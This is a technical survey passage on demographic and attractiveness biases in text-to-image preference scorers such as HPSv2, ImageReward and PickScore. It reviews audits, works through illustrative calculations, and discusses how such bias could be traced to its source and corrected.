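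A more specific version of the halo explanation, that attractive faces look more real, has mixed support. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025) showed people 109 photographs and told them that about half were AI-generated. Men were more likely to judge attractive faces real, while women were more likely to judge both attractive and unattractive faces real than faces of average attractiveness. Attractiveness explained only about 2% of the variation. PsyPost's *People worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* (2023) describes an experiment with both real and generated faces, in which people were less likely to judge attractive faces human.

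A question with a correct answer would separate the halo effect from preference better than another ranking task. An auditor could add the same small fault, such as a misshapen iris, to the original and beauty-filtered versions of a portrait, then show each version to different people and ask them to find any faults. If people miss the fault more often in the filtered version, attractiveness interferes with their judgement of quality. This test requires that the filter leave the eyes unchanged and that the fault be equally visible in both versions.

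Whichever explanation is right, the scorer is biased relative to raters' taste only if it favours attractive faces more or less than the raters do. An auditor could check this by scoring the 400 portraits from the user study and comparing how strongly attractiveness affects the scores with how strongly it affects the participants' rankings. For example, if two faces differ by one standard deviation in attractiveness, and the more attractive one has a 60% chance of being ranked higher by participants but a 75% chance of getting the higher score, the scorer exaggerates the participants' taste.

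## Testing gender, race and sexualized content

HPSv2 and ImageReward tend to score pictures of White people higher than matched pictures of other people, even when the prompt describes someone unpleasant. Several scorers also give higher scores to pictures of men or of women depending on the occupation in the prompt. Most of this evidence comes from Abdel Magid and colleagues, who scored existing images and optimized new ones.

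### Matched images and four kinds of prompt

The three image sets, CausalFace, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS, contain groups of synthetic images that differ mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. CausalFace shows faces, SocialCounterfactuals shows people at work, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and surroundings. The matching is imperfect because images in a group can also differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

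Abdel Magid and colleagues scored the images using prompts from four families, such as "A photo of a friendly person" or "A photo of a nurse".

| Prompt family | What the prompts describe | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype Content Model | Warmth and competence | Friendly, honest, skilled |
| ABC model | Power and status, beliefs, goodwill towards others | Wealthy, meek, liberal, dishonest |
| DALL-Eval descriptors | Other descriptions, some of them loaded | Seductive, exotic, thug |
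| Occupations | Jobs | Nurse, handyman |

SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS used each occupation prompt only with images of that occupation. A face from CausalFace gives no sign of the person's job, so a scorer has only the face to compare with the word "nurse".

### Reading the regression

For each scorer, image set and prompt, the researchers fitted

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

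The scores are standardized, so the coefficients are in standard deviations. With more than two racial groups, β₁ and β₃ each become several coefficients, one for each group other than the reference group.

Suppose the average scores for "A photo of a nurse" are as follows (these numbers are invented):

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Black | −0.30 | 0.00 |

If White men are the reference group, β₂ is 0.50, so pictures of White women score half a standard deviation higher than pictures of White men. The interaction β₃ is −0.20, so the gender gap is 0.20 smaller among Black subjects, or 0.30. In the paper's plot of occupations, β₂ is instead the women's average minus the men's, which would be 0.40 here. An auditor should state which definition applies, because the two can differ when the gender gap varies by race.

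A gap reported in standard deviations also needs to be converted to raw score points to judge its practical size. If PickScore's standard deviation in an image set is 0.6 points, a gap of 0.50 standard deviations is 0.3 points, and PickScore predicts that 57% of raters would choose the higher-scoring picture. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the same gap is 1 point, and the predicted share is 73%.

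Abdel Magid and colleagues treated a coefficient as significant at p < 0.05. With so many regressions, some coefficients would meet that threshold by chance, so patterns that recur across prompts and image sets are more convincing than any single result.

### Which racial groups score highest

The researchers also ranked the images within each matched group by score and averaged the ranks for each race. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest across the image sets, and ranked White men above White women. PickScore, VQAScore and CLIP showed smaller differences, though CLIP generally ranked Black subjects last.

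Negative prompts help show whether a scorer that ranks White subjects first for "honest" has learned a flattering stereotype. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects first for negative words such as "dishonest" as well as positive ones, which a flattering stereotype can't explain. VQAScore, by contrast, ranked White subjects highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones.

The two patterns can be separated in the same way as a scorer's taste for realism and its response to a requested style. If L₊ is the White subject's lead over a Black subject with a positive prompt and L₋ is the lead with a negative one, then

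general preference = ½ (L₊ + L₋)

link between race and the trait = ½ (L₊ − L₋)

Leads of 0.4 and 0.3 would give a general preference of 0.35 (their average) and a link of 0.05 (half their difference), which resembles the pattern for HPSv2 and ImageReward. Leads of 0.3 and −0.3 would give a general preference of 0 and a link of 0.3, which is closer to the pattern for VQAScore. An audit that used only neutral prompts could miss this second pattern because the leads cancel out.

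Average ranks don't show how large the gaps between groups are. A group that always came first by 0.01 points would have the same average rank as one that always came first by a full point, so the size of the gaps has to come from the regression.

### Occupations and employment shares

Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps for each scorer, an average of 27.4 named an occupation, apparently on CausalFace, though this is less striking if most of the prompts named occupations. The gaps correlated with the share of women in each job in US labour statistics, and the scorers tended to give higher scores to the gender that held most of the jobs in an occupation.

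This could be a reasonable inference when the picture contains no other evidence. Women are 47.1% of US workers in the statistics used. If an occupation is 90% women, a randomly chosen working woman is about ten times as likely as a working man to have that job:

(0.90 / 0.471) / (0.10 / 0.529) ≈ 10

A scorer that estimates how likely someone is to be a nurse from their face alone would therefore score women higher. But this defence weakens when the picture also contains clues to the job. If a uniform and a hospital ward make it 99% likely that a man is a nurse, multiplying the odds by ten for a woman gives 99.9%, so the two probabilities should be almost equal. The gaps shrank in SocialCounterfactuals, where clothing and surroundings give such clues, but they did not disappear.

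Employment shares also fail to explain one part of the pattern. For many occupations, scorers gave men higher scores even though most workers are women, while the reverse did not happen for jobs held mostly by men. A line fitted across occupations would separate the two effects:

women's lead = a + b × (women's share of the job − 47.1)

Here b measures how closely the scorer tracks employment, and a is the women's lead in a job with an average share of women. If a is −0.2 and b is 0.01, men lead in occupations where women hold less than about 67% of the jobs. In an occupation that is 60% women, men would lead by about 0.07 standard deviations.

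Under the definition of bias used for these audits, a gender gap in scores that tracks employment is a bias when the scorer is supposed to measure faithfulness or image quality. The prompt "A photo of a nurse" doesn't specify a woman, so a good picture of a male nurse satisfies it equally well. The gap would not be a bias if the scorer were meant to estimate how likely the caption is to accompany the picture on the web. Few people use a scorer for that, though CLIP is trained to do something close to it.

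Even an association that reflects real statistics can distort what users see. Suppose one of two candidate pictures shows a man and the other a woman, and pictures of men score half a standard deviation higher on average. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for each gender, the picture of the man scores higher about 64% of the time. Best-of-n selection would then show users a larger share of men than the generator produced.

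### Sexualized content

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used noise optimization to see how pictures change as their scores rise. Their prompts, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", combined two genders, six racial groups and 35 objects or activities, though some left out the race, the activity or both. The researchers optimized pictures from three one-step generators for 100 steps and compared each result with its starting picture.

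An automatic classifier rated each picture's sexual or otherwise unsafe content as neutral, low, medium or high, and anything above neutral counted as flagged. After optimization with PickScore, the share of flagged pictures rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The paper gives these figures as "19%" and "7%", but its formula subtracts one rate from the other, so a rise of 19 would take the share from 5% to 24%, for example. Many of the flagged pictures might contain only mild content.

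Classifiers of this kind may treat women's bodies differently. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 36 of 4,614 generated pictures. Women accounted for 35% of the source images but 52% of the flagged results. This could be because the checker is oversensitive or because the generator sexualizes women, so a test should use more than one classifier.

Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore also measured exposed skin:

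skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

Each term in this measure is an area in the picture. PickScore increased the measure 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones, so the gender difference doesn't depend only on the classifier.

PickScore raised both measures more than any other reward in the study, but the paper's text doesn't state how much they rose with Incompression, the untrained reward used as a control. The main text also says Incompression rewards fine detail, while the formula in the supplement rewards its absence. Without clear numbers for this control, we can't tell how much of the 19 points comes from PickScore's preferences.

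*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence from fixed pairs. It used an inpainting model to cover the exposed areas in explicit images with clothing. On 197 pairs with obvious nudity, PickScore gave the clothed version a clearly higher score only 3.1% of the time, and HPSv2.1 only 1.1%.

These figures probably exaggerate the preference for nudity. A language model captioned the pairs, and when a caption mentions nudity, the explicit picture matches it better. In another subset, whose captions only hint at the content, PickScore's figure was 48.2%. The painted clothing may also look worse than the original picture. For HPSv2.1, many of the failures could be ties, because the benchmark counts a small lead as a tie and its figures imply ties in about half of all safety pairs. The averages reported for these subsets also don't match the individual columns, so the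 results need checking.

A cleaner test would start with an image of a clothed person and a prompt that doesn't mention clothing, such as "a person holding a phone". The auditor would repaint the clothes twice, once with similar clothes and once with more revealing ones, and compare the scores of the two versions. Doing this for men and women would show whether the scorer rewards exposed skin and whether the reward depends on gender.

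### Drift towards White-presenting images

In a second optimization test, each prompt named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender. Generators rarely produce every group from such a prompt, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that produced each one. For example, they used three reference pictures to guide changes to the noise until "photo of a doctor working in a hospital" produced a Black woman. They then optimized the noise for a higher reward score.

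On average across the generators, 89.2% of the pictures initially classified as non-White became White-presenting with HPSv2, compared with 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Most pictures initially classified as White stayed White. More than 39% of female subjects became male with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP.

These percentages don't measure gaps in score, because a picture counts the same whether its score rose a little or a lot. Part of the drift may also come from the generator. If a generator usually produces a White man for "doctor", noise chosen to produce a Black woman may lie in a small, unstable region where almost any change could return the picture to the usual result. A comparison with the untrained reward could have measured this effect, but the text gives no figures for it here either.

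The reverse test suggests that the scorers contribute to the shift toward White subjects. When the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, non-White subjects mostly kept their apparent race. With HPSv2 and ImageReward, more subjects from other groups also became Black. If disturbing the noise were enough to make people White, lowering the score should have done so too. Both scorers also ranked White subjects first in fixed images, which is consistent with the shift.

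The differences between scorers are harder to interpret because the method gives each scorer's gradient its own weight, so HPSv2 may have moved the noise further than CLIP did. A control that moves the noise the same distance in a random direction would help separate the scorer's effect from the generator's own tendencies.

Mannering and colleagues found a similar shift towards lighter skin when they aligned generated faces with preference scores, but the faces also became more female. Abdel Magid and colleagues found a shift towards male faces for ImageReward. Portrait prompts and occupation prompts may bring out different preferences, so neither result supports a general claim that scorers favour men or women.

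### The risk of measuring race with CLIP

This test also uses CLIP to classify race. The researchers took portraits from the Chicago Face Database of people who had reported their own race and gender, and averaged the CLIP image vectors for each of eight groups. They then assigned each generated picture to the group with the closest average.

HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so optimizing against them changes the features a CLIP classifier relies on. An optimized picture could move closer to the average for White men because its lighting, texture or background changed, even if people still saw a Black woman. The search for starting noise also used CLIP, so it could have produced pictures that matched a group's CLIP features better than they matched its appearance.

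CLIP itself has a gender bias. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes an earlier study in which about 6.4 of the top 10 images for gender-neutral searches showed men.

This is less of a concern because the classifier used a different CLIP model (ViT-L/14) from the one HPSv2 is based on (ViT-H/14), and because ImageReward, which is based on BLIP, produced nearly as much drift as HPSv2. The networks still learned from similar web data, so they may share associations. If people labeled a random sample of the starting and optimized pictures without knowing which were which, their labels would show how much of the drift is visible.

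This problem doesn't affect the ranking results, because the makers of the matched sets specified the intended race and gender in advance.

### MJ-Bench's equality test

Chen and colleagues tested a broader range of scorers for equal treatment. They edited pictures of people to vary age, race, gender, nationality and religion, and matched them with 80 occupations. A smaller set varied age, race and gender across 60 fields of study. A pair of images passes if their scores differ by less than a fixed threshold. The table gives the share of pairs that passed.

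| Scorer | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 31.1% | 30.8% |
| ImageReward | 40.4% | 36.8% |
| HPSv2.1 | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| CLIP | 57.8% | 55.5% |
| LAION predictor | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 69.1% |

PickScore appears to treat demographic groups least equally, but the test doesn't show which groups it favours. Its low pass rate may partly reflect a wider spread of scores, since Chen and colleagues also found that it separated good pictures from bad ones by larger margins than other scorers did. A scorer that gave every picture the same score would pass every pair, even though it couldn't tell good pictures from bad. Dividing each scorer's gap between demographic groups by its gap between a clean and a distorted picture would make the comparison fairer.

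The rating scale matters as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o passed 66.6% of pairs when it rated pictures from 0 to 5, but only 26.2% when it rated them from 0 to 10. Coarser scales round away small differences.

The gender column may also contain an error. For five of the six scorers in the study, its value equals the reported average over all five attributes, even where the actual mean of the five columns is different.

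MJ-Bench asked GPT-4o and similar models how likely the pictured person was to have the stated occupation, and treated the same answer for everyone as correct. As the nurse example shows, equal answers can be inaccurate when the picture contains little evidence of occupation. Asking how well the picture shows a nurse would better suit the purpose of an image scorer.

MJ-Bench reports two other measures, based on the standard deviation and on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Both rescale the scores to between −1 and 1, then divide by the average rescaled score. Two scorers with equally large gaps between groups can get different results if their average scores differ, and the measures become unreliable when the average is close to zero.

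### Newer audits of vision-language models

Recent audits cover newer models, but most don't test whether a scorer prefers a particular race or gender. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether scorers favor a stereotypical picture over one that matches the prompt. One part of its benchmark covers religion, nationality and sexual orientation. A typical prompt asks for an uneducated person in a study with exactly one closed book on the desk. One picture gets the scene right but shows a person who doesn't fit the stereotype, while the other shows a stereotypical person but gets one detail of the scene wrong.

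| Scorer or judge | Correct picture scored higher |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 28% |
| PickScore | 34% |
| HPSv2 | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38% |
| VQAScore | 47% |
| ImageReward | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 51% |
| Majority of human annotators | 86% |

Each figure comes from 300 pairs, so the margin of error is about six points at most. A scorer unaffected by either the stereotype or the wrong detail would be right about half the time. CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 are right much less often than that, so something about the wrong pictures raises the scores these models give them.

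The stereotype could explain the result, but so could the wrong detail, for example if extra books make a picture look richer. The results near 50% may only show that a scorer misses such details. Ties also count as failures, which could lower the result of a judge that often gives equal ratings. Adding pictures of the stereotypical person in the correct scene and the other person in the wrong one would separate the effect of the stereotype from that of the detail, as the two-by-two test does for appeal and faithfulness.

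*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses a better design for testing race and gender. Its 480 images are real photographs edited to change only the facial features related to race and gender, so clothing and background stay the same. They cover six occupations and ten demographic groups. Five vision-language models still treated the groups differently, and the differences varied with the task. But the tasks were decisions about people, such as recommending a salary, so the results don't show how these models would score the images.

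Question wording can also change the result. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) found this in *Ask Me Again Differently*, which tested five vision-language models for gender, race, age and skin-tone bias. They recommend asking each question in several ways.

Random variation is also a problem for judges that write out a rating. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, asked models to rate the same edited images twice on a scale from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.5's ratings of how well the edit followed the instruction changed by about 1.4 points on average, and GPT-5.5's by about 0.9. A demographic gap of half a point in a single pair could easily be noise, so an auditor needs repeated ratings and many pairs. The paper's audit tested 13 cues, including stickers, captions and invented majority opinions, but none changed a person's race or gender.

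None of these audits tests HPSv3 for racial or gender preferences. Results for older versions can't substitute for such a test, because they differ from one version to the next. In *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), HPSv2's gender score was very different from plain CLIP's, but HPSv2.1's was not.

### Skin lightness and perceived race

Xu found no strong preference for lighter or darker skin on real faces. This is compatible with the finding that HPSv2 and ImageReward rank White subjects highest, because Xu changed only skin lightness, and people also perceive race from other cues, such as hair texture and face shape. Lightening a Black person's skin by a moderate amount does not make the person look White.

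Xu's method also misses the kind of difference that Abdel Magid and colleagues measured. Xu compares each edited portrait only with its own original, so a score gap between a White person's portrait and a matched portrait of a Black person doesn't appear in the analysis, however large it is.

The studies also used different prompts and images. Xu used the neutral prompt "a photo", while Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts about traits and jobs. Xu's main results come from photographs, while the three matched sets are synthetic. Since Xu found that skin-lightness effects on generated faces did not carry over to photographs, the racial rankings could also change on photographs. This possibility is a reason to repeat the matched test on photographs, but it is not evidence that the rankings are wrong. Xu likewise states that the results neither confirm nor refute the findings about race.

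Abdel Magid and colleagues considered classifying race by skin tone but rejected it, partly because skin tone estimates changed with the lighting and shading in generated pictures. The method would also have missed changes in hair or facial features during optimization.

An auditor could combine the two methods to measure how much lightness contributes to the gap. The auditor takes a matched pair of faces, then darkens the lighter skin and lightens the darker skin by equal amounts until both have the same measured lightness. This exposes both pictures to a similar penalty for editing. If the White subject's lead falls from 0.50 points to 0.45, lightness accounts for about a tenth of the gap, and the rest must come from other cues or from imperfect matching. If the lead almost disappears, lightness is the main cause for those images.

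## Tracing a bias to raters, training images or the base model

A preference scorer can get a bias from its base model, from the pictures in its training data or from the raters who chose between them. The source matters because recruiting different raters would not remove a bias that came from the base model. The best-studied case is HPSv2's tendency to give higher scores to pictures of men. This bias probably arose during preference training, but the evidence doesn't show that the raters preferred men.

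### Three kinds of evidence

| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same pictures with the base model and the finished scorer | Whether the bias existed before preference training | Whether the raters, the pictures or the training method caused a change |
| Count the raters' choices in the preference data | Whether pictures with the property won more often | Whether they won because of the property, and whether the scorer learned to favour it |
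| Change the data and retrain from the same base model | Whether the change alters the bias | Whether the original data had the same effect, if they were much less one-sided |

To separate the effect of the raters from that of the pictures, researchers need to have two groups of raters judge the same pairs, then train one scorer on each group's choices. Training two base models on the same choices would show which biases come from the base model. Xu and colleagues did this with CLIP and BLIP when they developed ImageReward, but they compared only accuracy. The CLIP version agreed with raters on 63.0% of test pairs and the BLIP version on 65.1%. Using both versions to score matched pictures of men and women would have shown whether the choice of base model also affects bias.

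### The gender gap before and after preference training

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues took all three steps for gender. Their main subject is video generation, but they tested the scorers on still pictures. They used the generator FLUX to make 100 pictures for each combination of 42 activities, seven ethnic groups and gender, with prompts such as "An East Asian woman is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen". Each scorer then rated the pictures against a prompt with "person" in place of "man" or "woman". The measure is

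gender gap = men's average standardized score − women's average standardized score

for the same activity and ethnic group, averaged over all combinations. A gap of +0.60 means that men score 0.60 standard deviations higher. If the scores follow bell curves, a random picture of a man then outscores a random picture of a woman about 67% of the time. (The study uses the same name, PBS, for a measure of how often men and women appear in videos. That measure can't exceed 1, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

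| Scorer | Gender gap | Change from CLIP | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | – | – |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | +0.68 | Below 0.001 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.62 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.41 |

Only HPSv2.0, the original version of HPSv2, has an average gender gap that clearly differs from CLIP's. Cai and colleagues describe HPSv2.1 and PickScore as preferring women and link this to the scorers' training data, but neither scorer's average gap differs significantly from CLIP's. In PickScore's average, shifts in opposite directions also partly cancel out. Compared with CLIP's, its gap moved 0.25 towards women for Latino subjects and 0.20 towards men for Indian subjects.

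This comparison requires the base model that each reward model was trained from. The study cites OpenAI's original CLIP, but PickScore and HPSv2 start from OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14. If the team scored the pictures with an OpenAI model, the changes in the table include differences between the two CLIP models. Comparing HPSv2.0 with HPSv2.1 avoids this problem because both have the same base. Their gaps differ by 0.70, so the base model alone can't explain HPSv2.0's preference for men. The cause must involve the preference data or the training method. Outsiders can't compare the two datasets because the data for HPSv2.1 have not been released.

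### What the raters' choices show

For the second step, Cai and colleagues used vision-language models to label the people in two preference datasets, and kept pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman. In HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2.0, raters chose the picture of the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they chose the picture of the woman more often for 11 of 18.

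These counts are weak evidence of a preference. If each activity were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. The counts also give every activity the same weight, regardless of how many pairs it has or how narrowly one gender won.

Pictures of men could also win comparisons for reasons unrelated to the raters' taste. When a prompt asks for a man and only one picture shows a man, a rater who chooses that picture is judging how well it matches the prompt. About a quarter of HPDv2's training prompts are captions of photographs from COCO, and these captions often mention a man or a woman. The study's description of its method doesn't mention removing such prompts.

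The generators are another possible cause, because most pairs in HPDv2 compare pictures from two different generators. Suppose generator A draws men in 70% of its pictures and generator B in 50%, and raters choose A's picture 80% of the time whoever it shows. In pairs with one man and one woman, the man comes from A 70% of the time. Men then win

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

or 62% of these pairs, although the raters ignore gender. An auditor can allow for this by fitting

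log-odds that picture 1 wins = (g₁ − g₂) + β (m₁ − m₂)

to pairs whose prompts name no gender. Here g is the strength of the picture's generator, and m is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. A positive β means that raters favour men when the generators are equally good.

A more basic problem with the study's figures on race is that they don't account for how often White people appeared in all the pictures raters saw. White people make up 43% of the people in HPDv2's preferred pictures and 40% in Pick-a-Pic's, which Cai and colleagues interpret as a strong preference for White people. But if half the people shown to HPDv2's raters looked White, a 43% share in the preferred pictures would mean that raters chose them slightly less often than others. By the study's reasoning, HPDv2's raters would also prefer Indian people (20.2%) to Southeast Asian people (1.4%) by a factor of more than 14. More likely,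 few pictures showed people whom the models labelled Southeast Asian. A better measure is how often raters choose the picture with a White person when only one of the two shows a White person.

### Retraining on one-sided choices

For the third step, the team trained two scorers from CLIP. They paired every picture of a man with every picture of a woman for the same activity and ethnic group, which gave 42 × 7 × 100 × 100, or 2.94 million pairs. They trained one scorer on labels that always marked the man's picture as better, and the other on labels that always marked the woman's. They also trained both on 537,660 face-free pairs from HPDv2. The gender gap rose to +1.53 for the first scorer and fell to −0.74 for the second.

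The experiment demonstrates that one-sided choices can give a CLIP model a gender preference in either direction. The size of the effect says little about HPDv2, however, because men won every pair in the artificial data and only a majority of activities in HPDv2. The team also built the training pairs from the pictures they later used to measure the gap, so part of the result could be memorization. The effects of the two label sets were unequal as well, with changes from CLIP of +1.60 and −0.67. (The study's table prints −2.27 for the second scorer, which is its distance from the first scorer, not from CLIP.)

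To test whether HPDv2's choices between men and women caused HPSv2.0's gap, researchers could train four scorers from the same base model:

- one on all of HPDv2
- one without the pairs that compare a man with a woman
- one without the same number of randomly chosen pairs
- one with every man–woman pair labelled as a tie

If removing the man–woman pairs cuts the gap from 0.60 to 0.10, but removing the random pairs leaves it near 0.60, the man–woman pairs cause most of the gap. If the gap stays near 0.60 in all four versions, the scorer may have learned to reward something else that is more common in FLUX's images of men, such as dramatic lighting. Each version needs several training runs, since two runs on identical data can also differ.

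A scorer's effect on a generator is a poor substitute for this test. Cai and colleagues trained a video generator against each scorer and measured the difference between the shares of men and women in its videos. The difference fell from 0.80 before training to 0.31 with the scorer that learned to prefer women, and to 0.23 with HPSv2.1. HPSv2.1 had the larger effect, although its own gender gap is only about a seventh of the other scorer's.

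### Two opposite findings about race

Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest scores of seven ethnic groups, but Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPSv2 ranked White people first. They point out that the Cai study is mainly about video, but this doesn't explain the conflict, because both studies scored still pictures.

To compare ethnic groups, Cai and colleagues converted each group's average standardized score z into a share, exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all seven groups. Equal scores would give each group 14.3%. With HPSv2.0, White people had 10.1% and Middle Eastern people, the highest-scoring group, had 17.4%. Taking logarithms approximately recovers the difference in scores:

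ln(0.174 / 0.101) ≈ 0.54

A difference of half a standard deviation between two groups is not small, even though the study reports White people's result as a deviation of only −0.042 from an equal share. White people's share was also 6 percentage points lower with HPSv2.0 than with CLIP, which contradicts the claim that HPSv2.0 inherited a preference for White people from its raters.

Gender could explain much of this difference. Prompts for this test, such as "a Middle Eastern person", specified ethnicity but not gender, so the mix of men and women depended on FLUX. If, for example, 90% of the Middle Eastern pictures and 40% of the White ones showed men, HPSv2.0's gender gap of 0.60 standard deviations would give the Middle Eastern pictures a lead of 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 standard deviations, even if ethnicity had no effect on the scores. Gender can't be the whole explanation, because White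 people also scored below average with HPSv2.1, which has almost no gender gap. The team could check how much gender matters without making new pictures by repeating the test on the set whose prompts specified both gender and ethnicity.

The studies differ in other ways too:

- **Scorer version.** Abdel Magid and colleagues call the scorer HPS and cite the HPSv2 paper, which leaves open whether they used version 2.0 or 2.1. The version alone can't reconcile the findings, since neither one ranked White people first on the FLUX pictures.
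- **Pictures.** FLUX made each picture separately, so naming an ethnicity may also have changed the clothes, the room or the colours. The matched sets limit such changes, but their generators may have drawn some groups better than others.
- **Prompts.** One study used everyday activities, the other traits and occupations. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may be unlike those in the scorers' training data.
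- **Summary measure.** Average ranks and average scores can disagree. If White people lead by 0.1 in four matched groups and trail by 1.0 in a fifth, they rank first in 80% of the groups but score 0.12 lower on average.

CLIP's results also differ between the two studies. It generally ranked Black people last on the matched sets but gave them a middling score on the FLUX pictures. This suggests that the pictures or prompts are a cause, unless the studies used different CLIP models.

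Scoring both picture collections with both versions of HPSv2 and both kinds of prompt would give eight results and show which difference reverses the ranking. The pictures should contain equal numbers of men and women from each group, and the analysis should report both ranks and average scores. Until then, neither finding supports a general claim that HPSv2 favours or disfavours White people.

### Who the raters were

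| Dataset | How people became raters | What their developers report about them |
|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | Contract work, after a trial ranking of 300 groups of pictures | Gender, age, education and working hours |
| Pick-a-Pic | Social media, then a login with Gmail or Discord | No demographic information |
| ImageReward's data | A professional annotation company | Most have at least a college-level education |
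| HPDv3, new pairs | A test against the choices of 20 professional artists | Matched the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs |

Wu and colleagues give the most detail about their raters. Their 57 contractors were 32 women and 25 men, and 50 were aged 35 or younger. The female majority makes it less likely that HPSv2.0 prefers men because its raters favoured their own gender, though the men may have labelled more pictures. The figures don't include nationality or ethnicity, so we can't tell from them whether raters favoured people who looked like them.

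Selection can also make raters more alike. Seven of the 57 contractors checked the others' work and compared applicants' top choices with their own. Applicants who often disagreed could still get the job by explaining their choices, but the final pool may partly reflect the checkers' taste, just as HPDv3's pool reflects the artists' taste. For ImageReward's test set, Xu and colleagues chose prompts labelled by annotators who agreed more with the researchers, so the scorer's reported accuracy partly measures how well it matches the researchers' taste.

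Only one person ranked each group of four pictures in HPDv2's training data. A researcher who knew who ranked each group could check whether a preference for men was widespread or came from a few raters. Pick-a-Pic allows this check because it includes anonymous user identifiers, which *Personalize at Test Time* used to study individual tastes. The 4,375 users in PickScore's training data averaged about 133 choices each, but Kirstain and colleagues initially allowed up to 1,000 interactions per user and later raised the limit. Retraining PickScore without the most active users would show how much they influence its scores.

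Repeated prompts are a similar concern. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples use prompts that occur more than 50 times. PickScore's training reduces the influence of repeated prompts by weighting each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurs.

### Sexual content in Pick-a-Pic

PickScore's tendency to sexualize pictures during noise optimization could come from its training data. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues drew ten random samples of 1,000 examples from Pick-a-Pic. From each example they kept the picture the user preferred, or a random one if the pictures tied. They used an object-detection model to list what each picture showed, then looked at which concepts occurred together.

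The researchers found pornography, sexualized pictures of women and girls, and child sexual abuse material. Some prompts asked for such content, but others did not, such as "Japanese redhead woman", which had produced a picture of a naked person. Kirstain and colleagues had filtered prompts using a list of banned phrases, which can't catch a sexual picture made from an innocuous prompt. They took the dataset offline after the researchers reported the problem.

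The audit shows that some sexualized pictures were marked as preferred in PickScore's training data, but not that users tended to choose them over the alternatives. That would require knowing how often such content appeared in the rejected pictures, a figure that is also missing for the share of White people. If both pictures in a pair were sexualized, one of them won unless the user declared a tie. The app also kept the winning picture on screen and replaced only the loser, so a picture that won five comparisons in a row counts as the preferred picture in five examples.

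Researchers could look at PickScore's training data for pairs where the prompt asks for neither nudity nor revealing clothes, but one picture shows an adult in a sexualized way and the other is ordinary. Users' choices in these pairs would show whether they preferred the sexualized picture. To test whether the pairs taught PickScore to reward exposed skin, researchers could retrain it without them and compare it with a version retrained without the same number of random pairs.

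## Correcting a biased score and judging an audit

The easiest way to correct a bias is to subtract an estimate of it from each score, which needs no retraining. Averaging several scorers takes more computation, and retraining a scorer or building separate scores takes far more work. All four remedies can leave part of the bias in place or create a new one.

### Adjusting scores afterwards

Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. For all other prompts, Mannering and colleagues look for a corrected score Ŝ that stays close to the original score S but reveals little about the face's predicted attractiveness A. They minimize

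‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ × I(A; Ŝ)

The first term measures how far the scores move. The second contains the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. They set it to eight times the variance of the scores, so the balance doesn't depend on the scorer's units. The correction itself is a straight line:

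Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

For each of five generators, they fitted β₀ and β₁ on 1,000 portraits and tested the correction on another 9,000. With HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09, so the correction removed about three quarters of the average rise in score with attractiveness. Across all 20 combinations of four scorers and five generators, the largest remaining correlation was 0.11.

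As an invented example, suppose PickScore rises by 0.8 points as predicted attractiveness goes from 0 to 1, and the average portrait has a predicted attractiveness of 0.6. Then β₀ = −0.8 and β₁ = 0.48 remove the whole slope and keep the average score unchanged.

| | Original score | Predicted attractiveness | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait 1 | 21.20 | 0.9 | 20.96 |
| Portrait 2 | 20.90 | 0.3 | 21.14 |

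The correction reverses the ranking. The predicted share of raters who would choose portrait 1 falls from 57% to 46%.

### What a correction can remove by mistake

The reversal is an error if the user asked for an attractive face. Suppose portrait 1 leads by 0.4 points for the prompt "a photo of an attractive face". The correction takes 0.48 points off that lead, so the less attractive portrait scores higher. The formula doesn't use the prompt, so someone has to switch the correction off for such requests, including indirect ones such as "a fashion model on a runway".

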